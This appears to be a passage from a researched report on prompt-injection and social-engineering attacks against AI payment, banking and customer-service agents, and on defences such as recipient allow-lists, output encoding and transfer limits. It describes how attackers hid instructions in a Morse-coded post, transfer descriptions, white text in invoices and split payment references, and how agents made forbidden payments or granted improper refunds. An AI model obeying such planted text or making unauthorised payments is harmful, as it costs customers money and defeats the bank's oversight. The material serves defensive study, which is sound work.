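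| Success rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 92% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt costs *c* and success pays *V*, the attacker makes money on average when the success rate *p* is greater than *c*/*V*. At Freysa's final fee, that meant a success rate above 444/47,316, or about 0.9%.

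The break-even chance of success was lower at the start. Starlog's *Freysa*, a summary of the project's documentation, gives an opening pool of $3,000, so the first $10 message needed only a 0.33% chance of success to break even. The rising fee never made the game a bad bet for a skilled player. The fee grew by 0.78% per message, but 70% of it went into the pool, so the break-even chance could not rise above 0.78/70, or about 1.1%, if ether's price stayed steady.

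Attacking a bank's chat assistant would usually cost far less. If an automated attempt cost ten cents (*c*) and could steal $500 (*V*), it would be profitable at any success rate (*p*) above 0.02%, or one in 5,000. A better model lowers *p*. The bank can also lower *V* with payment limits or raise *c* by requiring a fresh login for each attempt.

### Why one success in 482 is a weak estimate

The game was set to end at its first success, so the only evidence about the success rate is that it took 482 attempts. That gives an estimate of about 0.2%, but even if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.005% to 0.76%.

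The attempts were not independent. According to Starlog, the model kept at least ten earlier messages in its context, so each failure changed the input for the next attempt. Players could also study the code and learn from one another. They differed in skill as well, and according to Bitcoinist, the winner had experience with puzzles of this kind. A single success probability *p* doesn't fit every attempt, because a player who kept making emotional appeals may have had almost no chance, while the winning message might have worked on the first day.

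A larger contest in 2026 gives a better idea of how much successful attacks cluster. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, collected 4,371 attacks people had written against a simulated bank's payment agent, with $6,500 in prizes on offer, and replayed them on 14 models. At the three levels where the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, models acting alone made a forbidden payment in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about 0.18%. But all 140 came from 24 of the 790 sessions, and 67 came from one session. Treating the runs as independent would therefore make the 0.18% estimate seem much more precise than it is.

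One technique produced 112 of the 140 payments. The attackers included a forged result from the tool that verified recipients, so the models treated the recipient as already checked. This resembles the winning attack on Freysa, which misrepresented what a function did. The forged result worked on seven of the 14 models. Most successful attacks worked on only one or two models, so replacing a model may defeat a known attack but give little protection against the next.

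When a fixed rule checked the recipient before each payment, none of 69,297 runs sent money to a forbidden recipient. Uchibeke works for APort Technologies, the company behind that check, but has released the data. The true rate of forbidden payments could still be above zero. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest rate reasonably compatible with no such payments in *n* trials. Uchibeke uses the 790 sessions as *n*, because runs from one session are not independent, and gets an upper bound of 0.38% per session, which is not an estimate of how often the check fails.

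### From a public reply to a payment

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when people tag it. Bankr, a separate company, runs Bankrbot, which creates and transfers crypto tokens for X users who ask in ordinary language. According to ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*, Bankr creates a wallet for any X account that interacts with Bankrbot.

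Grok's wallet received its money almost by accident. On March 7, 2025, an X user asked Grok to name a token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot (DRB), and the user launched the token through Bankr, according to Bankless' *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (2025). The wallet then received a share of the fees whenever people traded DRB. ForkLog reported that within days the team behind Base, the network that recorded the trades, said the wallet had earned more than $200,000.

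On May 4, 2026, an attacker took three billion DRB from it. The fullest account is CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, which reconstructs four steps from posts on X:

1. The attacker identified a Bankr Club Membership NFT in a wallet associated with Grok. This unique digital token reportedly widened what the wallet could do.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok that contained a payment instruction in Morse code.
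3. Grok translated the message in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot.
4. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order and sent the tokens to the attacker.

The transfer is visible on Base's public ledger, but the evidence for the second and third steps is weaker. The attacker deleted the original post, and CryptoSlate could not review it. John writes in *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* that nobody has recovered the exact text, and mentions Morse code only as a technique from similar attacks. A report that MEXC republished cites Grok's own confirmation of the Morse code, but this is weak evidence because chatbots often describe their past behavior wrongly.

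### Where the authority entered

In the published accounts, Grok made no tool call. It translated a puzzle, as it would for anyone who asked, and the translation was dangerous only because Bankrbot accepted posts from Grok's account as payment orders. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports Bankr's explanation that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet.

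That rule is tolerable for a person, who usually means what they post, but Grok's account posts text that strangers have requested. X could correctly establish that the reply came from Grok's account, but this was not evidence that anyone entitled to the money wanted to spend it. Bankrbot was a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story.

The attacker also exploited the membership token. John reports that the wallet could make only limited transfers by default, and that the attacker unlocked the rest by sending it the token as a gift. If so, Bankr's software may have applied its membership rule correctly, but anyone can send a token to a public wallet, so holding the token did not verify membership. A bank would have the same weakness if it raised a customer's transfer limit whenever a large deposit arrived, because outsiders can make deposits too.

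CryptoSlate is more cautious about the token and treats it as one part of the wallet's permissions. According to Bankr's current support page, the original Club NFTs are only collectibles and do not grant membership. The page is undated, so it does not show whether Bankr changed the rule because of the theft.

Bankr had already found and fixed the most direct cause. In a March 7, 2025 post reproduced by BlockTempo, Bankr's founder wrote that someone had tricked Grok into sending away trading fees. Within a week, Bankr had stopped its bot from responding to Grok, The Block reported in *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025). The founder explained that Grok "was not designed to responsibly manage its own wallet", according to Coinlive. Bankr later rewrote its agent and left out that restriction. A routine test that sent the new version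 a post from Grok's account could have caught the omission.

Bankr and most of the press called the attack prompt injection. The label fits Bankrbot better than Grok, because a stranger's instruction reached the bot inside text that appeared to come from the account owner. Training Grok to refuse such translations might have stopped this attempt, but it would have relied on a general chatbot to protect a wallet that, according to Bankr's founder, nobody at xAI administered.

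Checking the payment itself is more direct. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that a rule on recipient and amount would give the same result however the attacker had manipulated the agent. The same rule would also have covered a mistake the paper describes, which involved no manipulation. An agent called Lobstar Wilde received a request for about $320 in cryptocurrency and sent its entire holding of one token, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate.

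Newer models resist many of these attacks. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes 20 trials in which Claude Opus 5.5 or a smaller Claude Haiku model operated a wallet on a test network. Six of the ten tasks contained hidden instructions. Both models ignored a fake invoice and a fake trading pool, but both proposed a deposit to a fraudulent service they found in the documentation. A list of permitted recipients blocked the deposit. In a scripted version of the same attack, two setups that used a language model to judge the transaction allowed it. There were few trials, and the agents had information showing that they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful. Still, a second model is probably a poor substitute for the list if it reads the same misleading text.

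### The loss and what came back

The sources give the same number of tokens but different values for them. BeInCrypto gives both $150,000 and $174,000, and CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives about $200,000, while OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives the whole range in an AI-generated summary. The price of a small token moves quickly, and selling three billion at once would probably lower it, so the attacker may have received less than any of these sums.

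Bankr's founder said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that the rest would be discussed with the DRB community. The missing 20% was worth $30,000 to $40,000 at the published valuations. According to the report on MEXC, however, all the funds were returned to the wallet, converted into other currencies. The 80% figure is more credible, because Bankr had little reason to understate the recovery and the DRB Task Force, which disputed much of Bankr's account, used the same number.

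Accounts differ on why the money came back. Some reports described the share the attacker kept as an informal reward for finding a bug. The task force called the incident theft and said the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community learned his personal details. If that is right, the recovery depended on the attacker being careless enough to be identified, and Bankr could not count on that happening again.

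### Limits, holds and recalls at a bank

A transfer on Base is final once the network has recorded it. A bank has more chances to intervene, because it can refuse a payment above a limit, hold an unusual one for review, or ask the receiving bank to send the money back. Holds and recalls work only if somebody notices the problem in time, and instant payments leave less time for both. A recall often fails when the thief has already moved the money on, as the DRB attacker did almost immediately.

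Bankr has since adopted payment controls closer to a bank's. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* lists default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. At the daily limit, stealing $174,000 would take 348 days. According to Bankr's developer documentation, owners can also restrict payments to approved recipients, with a default wait of 24 hours before a new recipient can be paid. Circle, which offers a competing agent wallet, sets a default cap of 100 units of its dollar-linked currency a month.

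Limits reduce what an attacker gains from each success, but they don't stop the attacker from spreading attempts across many accounts. Suppose a bank allows three attempts per account before referring the customer to an employee, and the model wrongly approves 0.5% of attempts. The chance of a loss on any one account is about 1.5%, but an attacker who tries 1,000 accounts can expect about 15 successes. To control total losses, the bank has to count attempts across accounts and recognize when the same person or script is making them.

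The success rate of attacks on Freysa does not predict the rate at a bank, which could be higher or lower. Freysa's attackers were paying volunteers who could read the code, which probably made them more persistent and better informed than most fraudsters. But its model had a much easier job, because it had no honest customers and could refuse everyone without inconveniencing anyone. A bank's assistant has to approve most requests, and an attacker may need only to resemble the customers it normally helps. Later sections cover measured success rates for service agents, which are a better guide.

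Fixed recipient lists are also less convenient at a bank, where customers regularly pay people for the first time. Uchibeke cautions that a permitted recipient does not prove that the requester was entitled to make the payment. A thief with access to a customer's account could still send money to an accomplice on the list.

The mistake in the Grok case could easily occur inside a bank. If an assistant summarizes customers' emails and a payment system accepts the summaries as instructions, the payment system can confirm only that the assistant sent the order. To decide properly, it needs verified facts about who made the original request and whether that person had authority over the account.

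Fortune (2026) reported in August on a later Grok product, a service from the payments company MoonPay in which Grok prepares a transaction and the user approves it with a passkey. A passkey is a cryptographic credential held on a device such as a phone. A public reply cannot approve the payment, however a stranger words the request. The user still has to notice if the recipient or amount is wrong.

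## Bank and contact-center assistants that read text written by strangers

Banks now run assistants with the same problem as Bankrbot, because strangers write some of the text in every customer's account. Anyone who sends a customer money can attach a description, and suppliers write the invoices that customers upload. The harm this text can do depends partly on what the assistant is allowed to do after reading it.

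### What the assistants may do

The simplest assistants mainly answer questions. Chee (2026), in *Singapore banks up AI game in apps with expenses tracking*, describes chatbots at Trust Bank, DBS and OCBC that let customers track their spending by asking questions in everyday language.

Other assistants change settings on cards and accounts. AIR, which Revolut began rolling out to its 13 million UK customers in April 2026, can freeze a card, set spending limits and pause recurring payments, according to Revolut's *Ask, and AIR makes it happen* (2026). The company promises that AIR cannot perform "sensitive actions" without the customer's biometric approval, but does not list those actions. The omission matters because freezing a card protects the money even if the wrong person asks, while raising a spending limit puts more money at risk. In Spain, BBVA's assistant, Blue, could handle up to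 150 types of account and card queries and transactions at launch.

Some assistants can move money. Starling Bank's *Starling launches UK’s first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026) describes an assistant that organizes bill payments and sets up automatic transfers into Spaces, which are pots within the customer's own account. A business version followed in August. According to Starling Bank's *Starling launches agentic AI assistant for business* (2026), an owner can tell the assistant to set aside 20% of last month's earnings for tax, and it calculates and transfers the amount. It also discusses suppliers' invoices and flags possible scams, so outsiders' claims about payments reach the same assistant that can move funds. Starling plans to add a new tool every week for the rest of the year, and each one could change what a hidden instruction could make the assistant do.

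In Brazil, Nubank (2024) let customers send instant transfers by text, voice or image on WhatsApp, with test limits of 200 reais per transfer and 2,000 reais a day. PicPay and Itaú Unibanco were also early adopters, according to Bloomberg Law's *WhatsApp, Generative AI Propel Brazil Into the Future of Finance* (2025). Nubank wrote that customers needed its own app only to activate the feature, while CryptoRank describes a brief switch to the banking app for a password or biometric check before each payment. The two accounts may describe different banks or dates. The extra check can help the customer catch a payment that the model has misread, if the app shows the recipient and the amount.

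Wells Fargo's assistant, Fargo, helps customers pay bills and send money through the payment network Zelle, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Says Convenience and Personalization Drive Adoption of Virtual Assistant*. The bank's chief information officer, Chintan Mehta, said its language model only works out what the customer wants, from text that the bank has stripped of names and account data. AIM Research's *Fargo Handled More Than 200 Million Requests Without Sending Customer Data* quotes him as saying that none of the bank's programming interfaces pass through the model. The model proposes an action and other software carries it out, but a misreading could still produce a wrong payment if neither the software nor the customer checks the details.

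Contact centers more often give the model to the employee. *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that more than 18,000 of the bank's representatives use EricaAssist, which summarizes why a client is calling and suggests what to do next, while the representative takes the action. In fraud work, MPA's *CommBank rolls out AI agent as it probes $1bn mortgage fraud* reports that CommBank (2026) has deployed an agent that looks for new scam patterns in payment data and writes rules to intercept them, and that staff must approve each rule. iTnews' *CBA continues building out generative AI capabilities* reported that the bank had earlier used AI to fill gaps in the information customers gave when disputing a transaction.

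Vendors' descriptions warrant more caution. *bunq builds intelligent banking assistant Finn with Claude*, a case study by the model's supplier, Anthropic, reports that Finn investigates failed payments and disputes, checks documents when people open accounts, and resolves over 80% of support tickets automatically. CX Today found that another supplier's case study gave both 82% and 70% as the automation rate. None of these figures separates answering a question from approving an action. Anthropic's page describes moving money on request as a feature bunq hopes to add.

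Most of the evidence on onboarding, the process of accepting new customers, concerns plans. American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* describes Goldman Sachs's plan to combine Claude agents with rule systems and human oversight. In a report written with OpenAI, BCG proposes an agent that condenses identity checks, sanctions screening and fraud signals into a risk summary, which people review before the bank decides. Neither source describes a model that accepts customers on its own.

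Large US banks have been stricter with other companies' agents. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), four of them reject agents that use a customer's login, and outside agents may view accounts but not move money on their own. View-only access prevents direct theft, but a bank's own assistant can do harm without moving any money.

### A two-cent transfer at bunq

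*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test of the assistant at bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Testers from Vissers and Van hamme's security firm, Blue41, made a bank transfer of €0.02 and wrote instructions to the assistant in the transfer's description field. This was the only hostile act in the test. It was indirect prompt injection, since the customer who later used the assistant had done nothing unusual.

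The instructions had no effect until the customer asked a routine question about recent transactions. The app then retrieved the records, including the testers' description, and passed them to the model with the question. The model followed the instructions and showed the customer what looked like a request from the bank to prove their identity again.

Many customers have learned to distrust phishing emails, but this message appeared inside the bank's own app after the customer had logged in, and it could mention real transactions. An attacker would need the victim's account details to send the transfer and would leave a record of the sending account, but neither is a large obstacle for a criminal who controls an account in someone else's name.

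The test took place under controlled conditions, and Blue41 reports no real victims. It also gives no success rate, so the result shows that the attack was possible but not how reliably it worked. Blue41 sells software that monitors AI agents, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but bunq evidently took the finding seriously enough to change its assistant.

Blue41 and the bank discussed showing the model fewer free-text fields, separating data from instructions, restricting links in its answers, and watching for unusual behavior. Blue41 then confirmed that the bank's changes had resolved the vulnerability, but did not specify which of these remedies the bank had chosen. Restricting links is probably the easiest to enforce, because ordinary code can remove any web address that is not on an approved list. Customers could still see a false message with instructions to type a password into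 the chat or call a number.

### Code in an invoice

The second flaw combined a language model with cross-site scripting, one of the oldest weaknesses in web software. A website with this weakness inserts someone else's text into a page without marking it as plain text, and the visitor's browser runs part of it as code. That code can then do most of what the logged-in visitor can do.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) reports this flaw in the assistant of the firm's own business bank, which is unnamed. A researcher asked the assistant to add a payee whose name contained web-page markup. The assistant repeated the name in its reply, and the browser treated the markup as part of the page. A filter blocked the best-known way of turning such markup into running code but missed an obscure one. The researcher had code running within two minutes of first using the assistant.

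With more work, the researchers got the page to load a program from their own server and send requests to the bank as the logged-in customer. The bank had not set the browser policy that can stop a page from loading programs from unknown sites. The researchers retrieved only the customer's email address, but they judged that multi-factor authentication was the only remaining barrier to emptying the account.

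So far the researchers had attacked only themselves, because a customer would have had to type the malicious name into the chat. They then hid it in an invoice as white text on a white background. In this test, the customer only had to upload the invoice and ask the assistant to add the payee named in it. The assistant repeated the name, and the code ran.

The payment-reference test was less complete. References in SEPA, the European system for transfers in euros, hold at most 140 characters and exclude the symbols that web markup needs. The researchers encoded those symbols for the model to decode, then split the text between two one-cent payments. Old banking software would have displayed the references as harmless text, but the model could reassemble them into markup.

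However, in the recorded demonstration the researchers also typed some of the decoding instructions into the chat by hand, because they were using their company's real account and wanted to limit suspicious payments and refusals from the assistant. The test shows that hostile text can travel through payment references and run as code. The firm's summary claims that a customer could set it off merely by asking for a list of transactions, which the test does not establish. That seems likely enough for a bank to act on, but the invoice is the stronger result.

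Positive Security reported the flaw on July 13, 2026. The bank at first classified it as affecting only the user who typed the text, which was true of the first test but not of the invoice. On July 15 the bank said it had fixed the problem. In a quick retest, the assistant's answers now seemed to be encoded every time, so browsers displayed markup as plain characters.

Output encoding is the standard defense against cross-site scripting. It works no matter how a stranger words the text, because code applies it after the model finishes, but it does not stop the model from following instructions in an invoice.

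### A forged sender accepted as the customer

In August 2026, Inti De Ceukelaire presented attacks on customer service bots at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. The attacks had earned more than $50,000 in rewards from companies that pay for reports of security flaws. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) does not name the companies, so it is unclear whether any are banks. Most of the flaws concern how a bot decides who is writing to it.

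Some bots let customers continue a chat by email and identified them by the sender's address. A sender can put almost anything in the visible "From" line, and at least one bot accepted a forged line as proof that the customer had written. De Ceukelaire used this to send the customer a phishing message from a company's support address. Where a bot could also look up account data, its reply sometimes went to the attacker as well as the customer.

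An email can carry more than one sender address, and a mail server's forgery checks don't protect a bot that reads a different address from the one the server checked. In one attack, the mail server authenticated the attacker's own address, but the bot looked up the account that matched another address in the same message. A designer can fix that mismatch by having the bot look up accounts using only the authenticated address.

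Even a genuine email may contain a stranger's words. Many out-of-office replies repeat the subject line of the message they answer. An attacker can pose as the support desk and email a customer with an instruction in the subject line. The customer's mail server will then send that instruction to the support bot with valid credentials. A bot that treats it as the customer's request makes the same error Bankr made with Grok's public replies. Requiring the customer to log in and approve the specific action would protect against this.

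The bots' step-up checks also had weaknesses. One bot required a code sent to the customer's email before changing a phone number, and it limited wrong guesses. But it counted them separately for each spelling of the address, so an equivalent spelling gave the attacker three more tries. Counting guesses by account would fix this. De Ceukelaire also took over an account through an automated phone line by trying combinations of the last four digits of a Social Security number, of which there are only 10,000.

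The example closest to a payment involved a forged approval. An attacker's email appeared to quote an earlier reply in which the support team agreed to a refund. The support software displayed the quoted lines as a separate message from the company, and the bot relied on them to grant a $4,200 refund. The write-up uses a made-up company and does not establish that any business lost the money. Approval should come from a verified record in the refund system, but the bot took it from the customer's email.

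Ayoub and De Ceukelaire list no fixes by the companies. A related report described how Chrome's built-in assistant could leak a login code while helping someone reply to an email. Google marked that report as one it would not fix.

### Why the filters missed the text

Both banks had filters. Blue41 illustrates that a detector can catch a crude injection with high confidence, while a subtler description is hard to distinguish from ordinary transaction data. The firm did not measure bunq's own filters in this comparison, but the description that got through to Finn was of the subtler kind, with no order to ignore earlier instructions and no other familiar sign of an attack.

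A filter of this sort estimates whether a piece of text is hostile. The harm in these cases depended on the text together with the customer's question, the other records in the model's context and the kinds of answer the assistant could give. A request to verify a name is normal in an invoice, but it became dangerous at the business bank because the assistant would repeat the name and the page would run it as code. Positive Security found that a direct command to the assistant triggered the safeguards more easily than a plausible reason for showing the name in full.

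A payment reference split across two payments can also get past a filter that checks each payment separately, because neither fragment is a working attack on its own and the model joins them afterwards. Checking the assembled context would help, but the forbidden symbols were still in their substitute form at that stage. Only a check on the finished answer would examine the markup that the browser receives.

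Stricter filters produce more false alarms. Suppose a bank receives 10 million payments a day, ten of which have instructions hidden in their descriptions, and its filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 harmless payments to catch nine of the ten attacks. An attacker can also open an account at the bank, send small payments to it and see which wording works, so a filter's success rate against known attacks probably overstates its success against new ones.

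The false alarms would be intolerable if the bank blocked all 10,000 payments, but they matter much less if it only withholds the descriptions from the model, since customers can still read them in the ordinary transaction list. A strict filter is therefore more practical here than in most fraud screening. Blue41 goes further and advises keeping a description out of the model's context whenever the question doesn't require it. Totaling last month's spending, for example, requires only amounts and dates. Explaining what a payment was for does require the description, so the bank then has to rely on limiting what the assistant can do with it.

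### What a wrongful payment would still have required

None of the three disclosures documents a model wrongly approving a real payment at a bank. Each would have needed something more.

| Flaw | What the stranger gained | Needed to release a payment | Needed to clear a fraud alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a transfer to a bunq customer | Control of a message to the customer | A customer who gives away enough to log in and approve a payment, or a payment tool that runs without separate approval | A tool that closes alerts on the model's reading of the transaction |
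| Code in an invoice at the business bank | Control of the customer's logged-in session | A way past multi-factor authentication | A button in the same session that confirms a suspicious payment without a second factor |
| Forged sender at a support bot | Treatment as the customer | A refund or transfer tool that relies on the sender's address | Permission for the bot to accept an emailed reply as the customer's confirmation |

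At bunq, the route through the customer doesn't require the model to authorize anything. The customer would hand over their credentials, and the bank would then apply its usual rules to the attacker's login and payment. The other route requires a payment tool, and the danger depends on where that tool can send money. If it can only move funds between the customer's own accounts, like Starling's transfers into Spaces, a hidden instruction could disrupt the customer's budget but could not pay a thief. If the tool can pay a new recipient, the bank needs approval that the model can't supply.

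For the business bank, the strength of that approval depends on what the customer sees. A script running in the page could display one recipient and send a different one to the bank. A customer who then approved by entering only a code would be approving a payment they had not seen. A separate device that displays the recipient and amount from the bank's own record of the payment would give them a chance to refuse.

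Getting a fraud alert dismissed can be easier than creating a payment, because the payment already exists and the bank only needs a reason to believe it is genuine. An assistant that summarizes alerts might read a payment reference claiming that the customer had already confirmed the transfer. If software closed the alert based on that summary, the stranger who wrote the reference would have supplied the deciding evidence. The business bank advertises AI agents that continuously analyze transactions. Positive Security noted that these agents could also be targets, but did not test them.

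Requiring an employee to approve the closure helps only if the employee checks something other than the summary. Even reading the email may not be enough, because De Ceukelaire showed that one email can contain a harmless version for the person and a different version for the model, both valid under the email standard. The employee would open the message, find nothing wrong, and approve a recommendation based on the other version. A call to the number on file, or the customer's confirmation in the bank's own app, would give the employee evidence that did not come from the email's sender.

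## Tests of how often service agents give way

The tests at the two banks showed that a stranger's text can mislead an assistant, but not how often. Researchers have measured how often models give way in the more familiar case where the requester tries to talk the model into something it should refuse. The rates range from well under 1% to 100%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the model was able to do, how hard the attacker tried, and what the researchers counted as giving way.

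### One hundred improper requests

In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) had five models play customer service agents for ten businesses, including an airline, a hotel, a bank and a clinic's patient portal. For each business, Zhang prepared ten messages in which a customer asked for something improper, such as a waived charge or another person's records. Each model answered each message once, giving 500 replies. The models had no tools, and the conversation ended after the first reply.

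Zhang's measure was looser than a count of unauthorized concessions, which are benefits that an agent grants against its employer's policy. Two models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored how far each reply agreed to the request. A flat refusal scored 0, and a refusal with a useful alternative scored 3. A reply scored 4 if the agent agreed but admitted it lacked the authority or access to deliver, and 5 if it agreed fully. Zhang counted both 4 and 5 as successful attacks.

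Some of the successes were therefore empty promises, and even a score of 5 could not move money because the agents had no tools. Their instructions told them to follow company policy but did not include it, and mentioned caps on goodwill gestures without giving amounts. The agents had no written limit to break, so whether a concession was unauthorized depended on Zhang's choice of requests.

Zhang estimated each model's success rate after adjusting for differences between the businesses and between the two judges.

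| Model | Attacks that succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

The intervals support a rough grouping of the models but not a ranking. They separate DeepSeek from the bottom three models, and GPT-5 from the bottom two. GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o, so a newer model was not necessarily safer. But the intervals don't show whether DeepSeek was really worse than GPT-5, or GPT-4o worse than Claude. They are also probably too narrow, because Zhang calculated them by resampling individual observations, which seems to treat two judges' scores of the same reply as separate evidence.

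The two judge models ranked the attack techniques in nearly the same order. Messages that split a request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to join worked best, at 26%, and open demands to ignore the rules worked worst, at 10%. The judges' agreement does not show that either was right, and Zhang did not check their scores against a human's.

### Why the airline did worst

Attacks on the airline agent succeeded about 56% of the time, compared with 28% for the hotel agent and between 13% and 17% for the bank agent. For the patient portal, the housing service and the second-hand marketplace, the rate was only 2% to 6%. The airline agent accounted for about a third of all successful attacks.

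Zhang does not explain the result. The agents' instructions were similar, so they seem an unlikely cause. The airline's agent was told to be agreeable and reassuring, but the bank's and the car dealer's agents were also told to be agreeable, and they gave way far less.

The requests differed more. In the published airline examples, users ask the agent to waive a fare difference or refund a ticket in full, which airline staff sometimes do. Most of the patient portal examples are requests for medical records, which a model might refuse to release in any role, and that agent's instructions also cited a health privacy law. The hotel agent, which came second, received requests both for free services and for other guests' details. Models probably gave way more often when the request resembled ordinary customer service. If so, a bank's assistant would be more likely to give way on fee waivers and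 account resets than on requests that sound criminal.

Zhang's intervals place the airline above every other business, but they are based on only ten messages per business. There is fairly good evidence that these ten airline messages worked better than the others, and much weaker evidence that airline support in general gives way more often. Zhang also warns against drawing that broader conclusion from the ranking.

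### Attackers who had read the policy

A model without tools can promise a refund but cannot issue one. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) counted only forbidden actions that an agent carried out in a simulated system. They adapted τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents at an airline and an online shop. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes each task as having a customer with an identity and a goal, and a database that holds the true state of the account. A model plays the customer, while the agent under test follows a written policy and uses tools to read and change the records.

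Nakash and colleagues selected 20 airline tasks in which the customer wanted something the policy forbade. They created 30 shop tasks by adding a rule that the agent must authenticate customers before any sensitive action. Their attacker was a team of models with access to the full policy. One found the relevant rules, another devised a false premise, a third listed true facts the customer should not mention, and a fourth talked to the agent. For instance, a customer with a nonrefundable ticket might claim to have bought insurance and leave out the fare class.

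The table shows the results with GPT-4o playing the customer. Each task ran four times, and the "within four runs" columns count tasks in which at least one run succeeded.

| Agent | Airline, per run | Airline, within four runs | Shop, per run | Shop, within four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 85.0% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 80.0% | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.5% | 90.0% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
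| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.8% | 85.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 80.0% | 100.0% | 31.7% | 46.7% |

In the airline tests, GPT-4o made the forbidden change in 42.5% of runs when the simulated customer simply asked for it. Emotional pressure raised that to 50%, or six more runs out of 80. Planned deception made a real difference, but most of the failures would have happened without it, because the agent often did not apply its policy to a plain request.

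The shop's rule was simpler, and most agents enforced it much better. It required authentication every time, whereas the airline's rules had exceptions for insurance, illness and flights the airline had cancelled, and each exception gave the attacker something false to claim. Zhang's airline result may have a similar cause. Software can look up whether a booking is insured, so checking the booking record before any cancellation would make a false claim of insurance useless.

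Nakash and colleagues also tried three changes to the agent's instructions. Telling it that the policy outranked the customer's words did not reliably help. Repeating the relevant rules before every reply helped most in a single run, but in more than 80% of cases the attack still succeeded at least once in four runs. This is about as much improvement as Windley's argument implies better wording can bring.

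The airline percentages come from 20 tasks, so one task can move a figure by up to five points. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates should not be applied to an assistant that a bank installs now.

### A public competition, and newer models

In March and April 2025, the security firm Gray Swan ran a competition for human attackers with backing from the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, attacking 22 models about 1.8 million times in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts produced a policy violation, such as unauthorized access to data or an illicit financial action.

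Direct attacks, in which the participant spoke to the agent, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and indirect prompt injection succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden actions through tools, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The direct rates measure how often participants persuaded the agent making the decision, though readers of headlines about the competition could easily think the higher rates do.

Although the success rate per session was low, participants eventually got every model to commit every kind of violation they targeted. The organizers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. One try was enough for 20% to 60% of the targeted violations, and most models reached nearly 100% within 10 to 100 tries. These attacks had already worked, so the replay measured exposure to known attacks rather than a new attacker's chance of success. More capable models were not consistently harder to break.

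These results are now dated. Gray Swan has repeated the competition with newer models, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The later rounds test indirect injection, including attempts to cause unintended payments. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers a different danger, describing hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to get harmful content out of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

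Uchibeke's replays against a payment agent succeeded about 0.18% of the time, which suggests that crude attacks have become much less effective. It is harder to tell whether the same is true of plausible lies. A model can often recognize a demand for harmful content from the request itself, but a customer who lies about ticket insurance is making an ordinary request.

### Getting the same case right every time

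A bank also needs its agent to handle honest cases correctly, and to do so again when the next customer brings the same problem. τ-bench measures this with pass^k, the chance that an agent handles the same case correctly in all of *k* independent runs. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that case is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all the runs:

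pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

With three successes in four runs, for example, pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%. The benchmark then averages over all its cases.

The chance that an agent is right in all *k* tries falls quickly as *k* grows. An agent that is right 90% of the time on a case will be right twice in a row 81% of the time, four times in a row 66% of the time, and eight times in a row only about 43% of the time (0.9^8). Attack tests, including those by Nakash and colleagues, usually report instead the chance that an attack succeeds at least once in *k* tries, which follows the formula given for Freysa.

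The 43% figure holds only if the agent has the same 90% chance of success on every case. An agent that always solved nine cases out of ten and never solved the tenth would also average 90%, but its pass^8 would be 90%. By testing, a bank can find a case that the agent always fails and send it to an employee. Failures that occur on only some attempts are harder to find, and a requester who asks again is more likely to benefit from one.

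The original τ-bench is small. *CAST* (2026) counts 115 shop tasks, covering returns, cancellations and changes of address, and 15 tools, seven of which can change records. It also describes τ-trait, a later version with more varied customers. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ²-bench added 114 telecom tasks in which both the customer and the agent can act on the system.

τ-bench mostly checks whether the database ends in the right state, which is a weakness for testing authorization because in some tasks the right outcome is to change nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks.

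### Banking tasks

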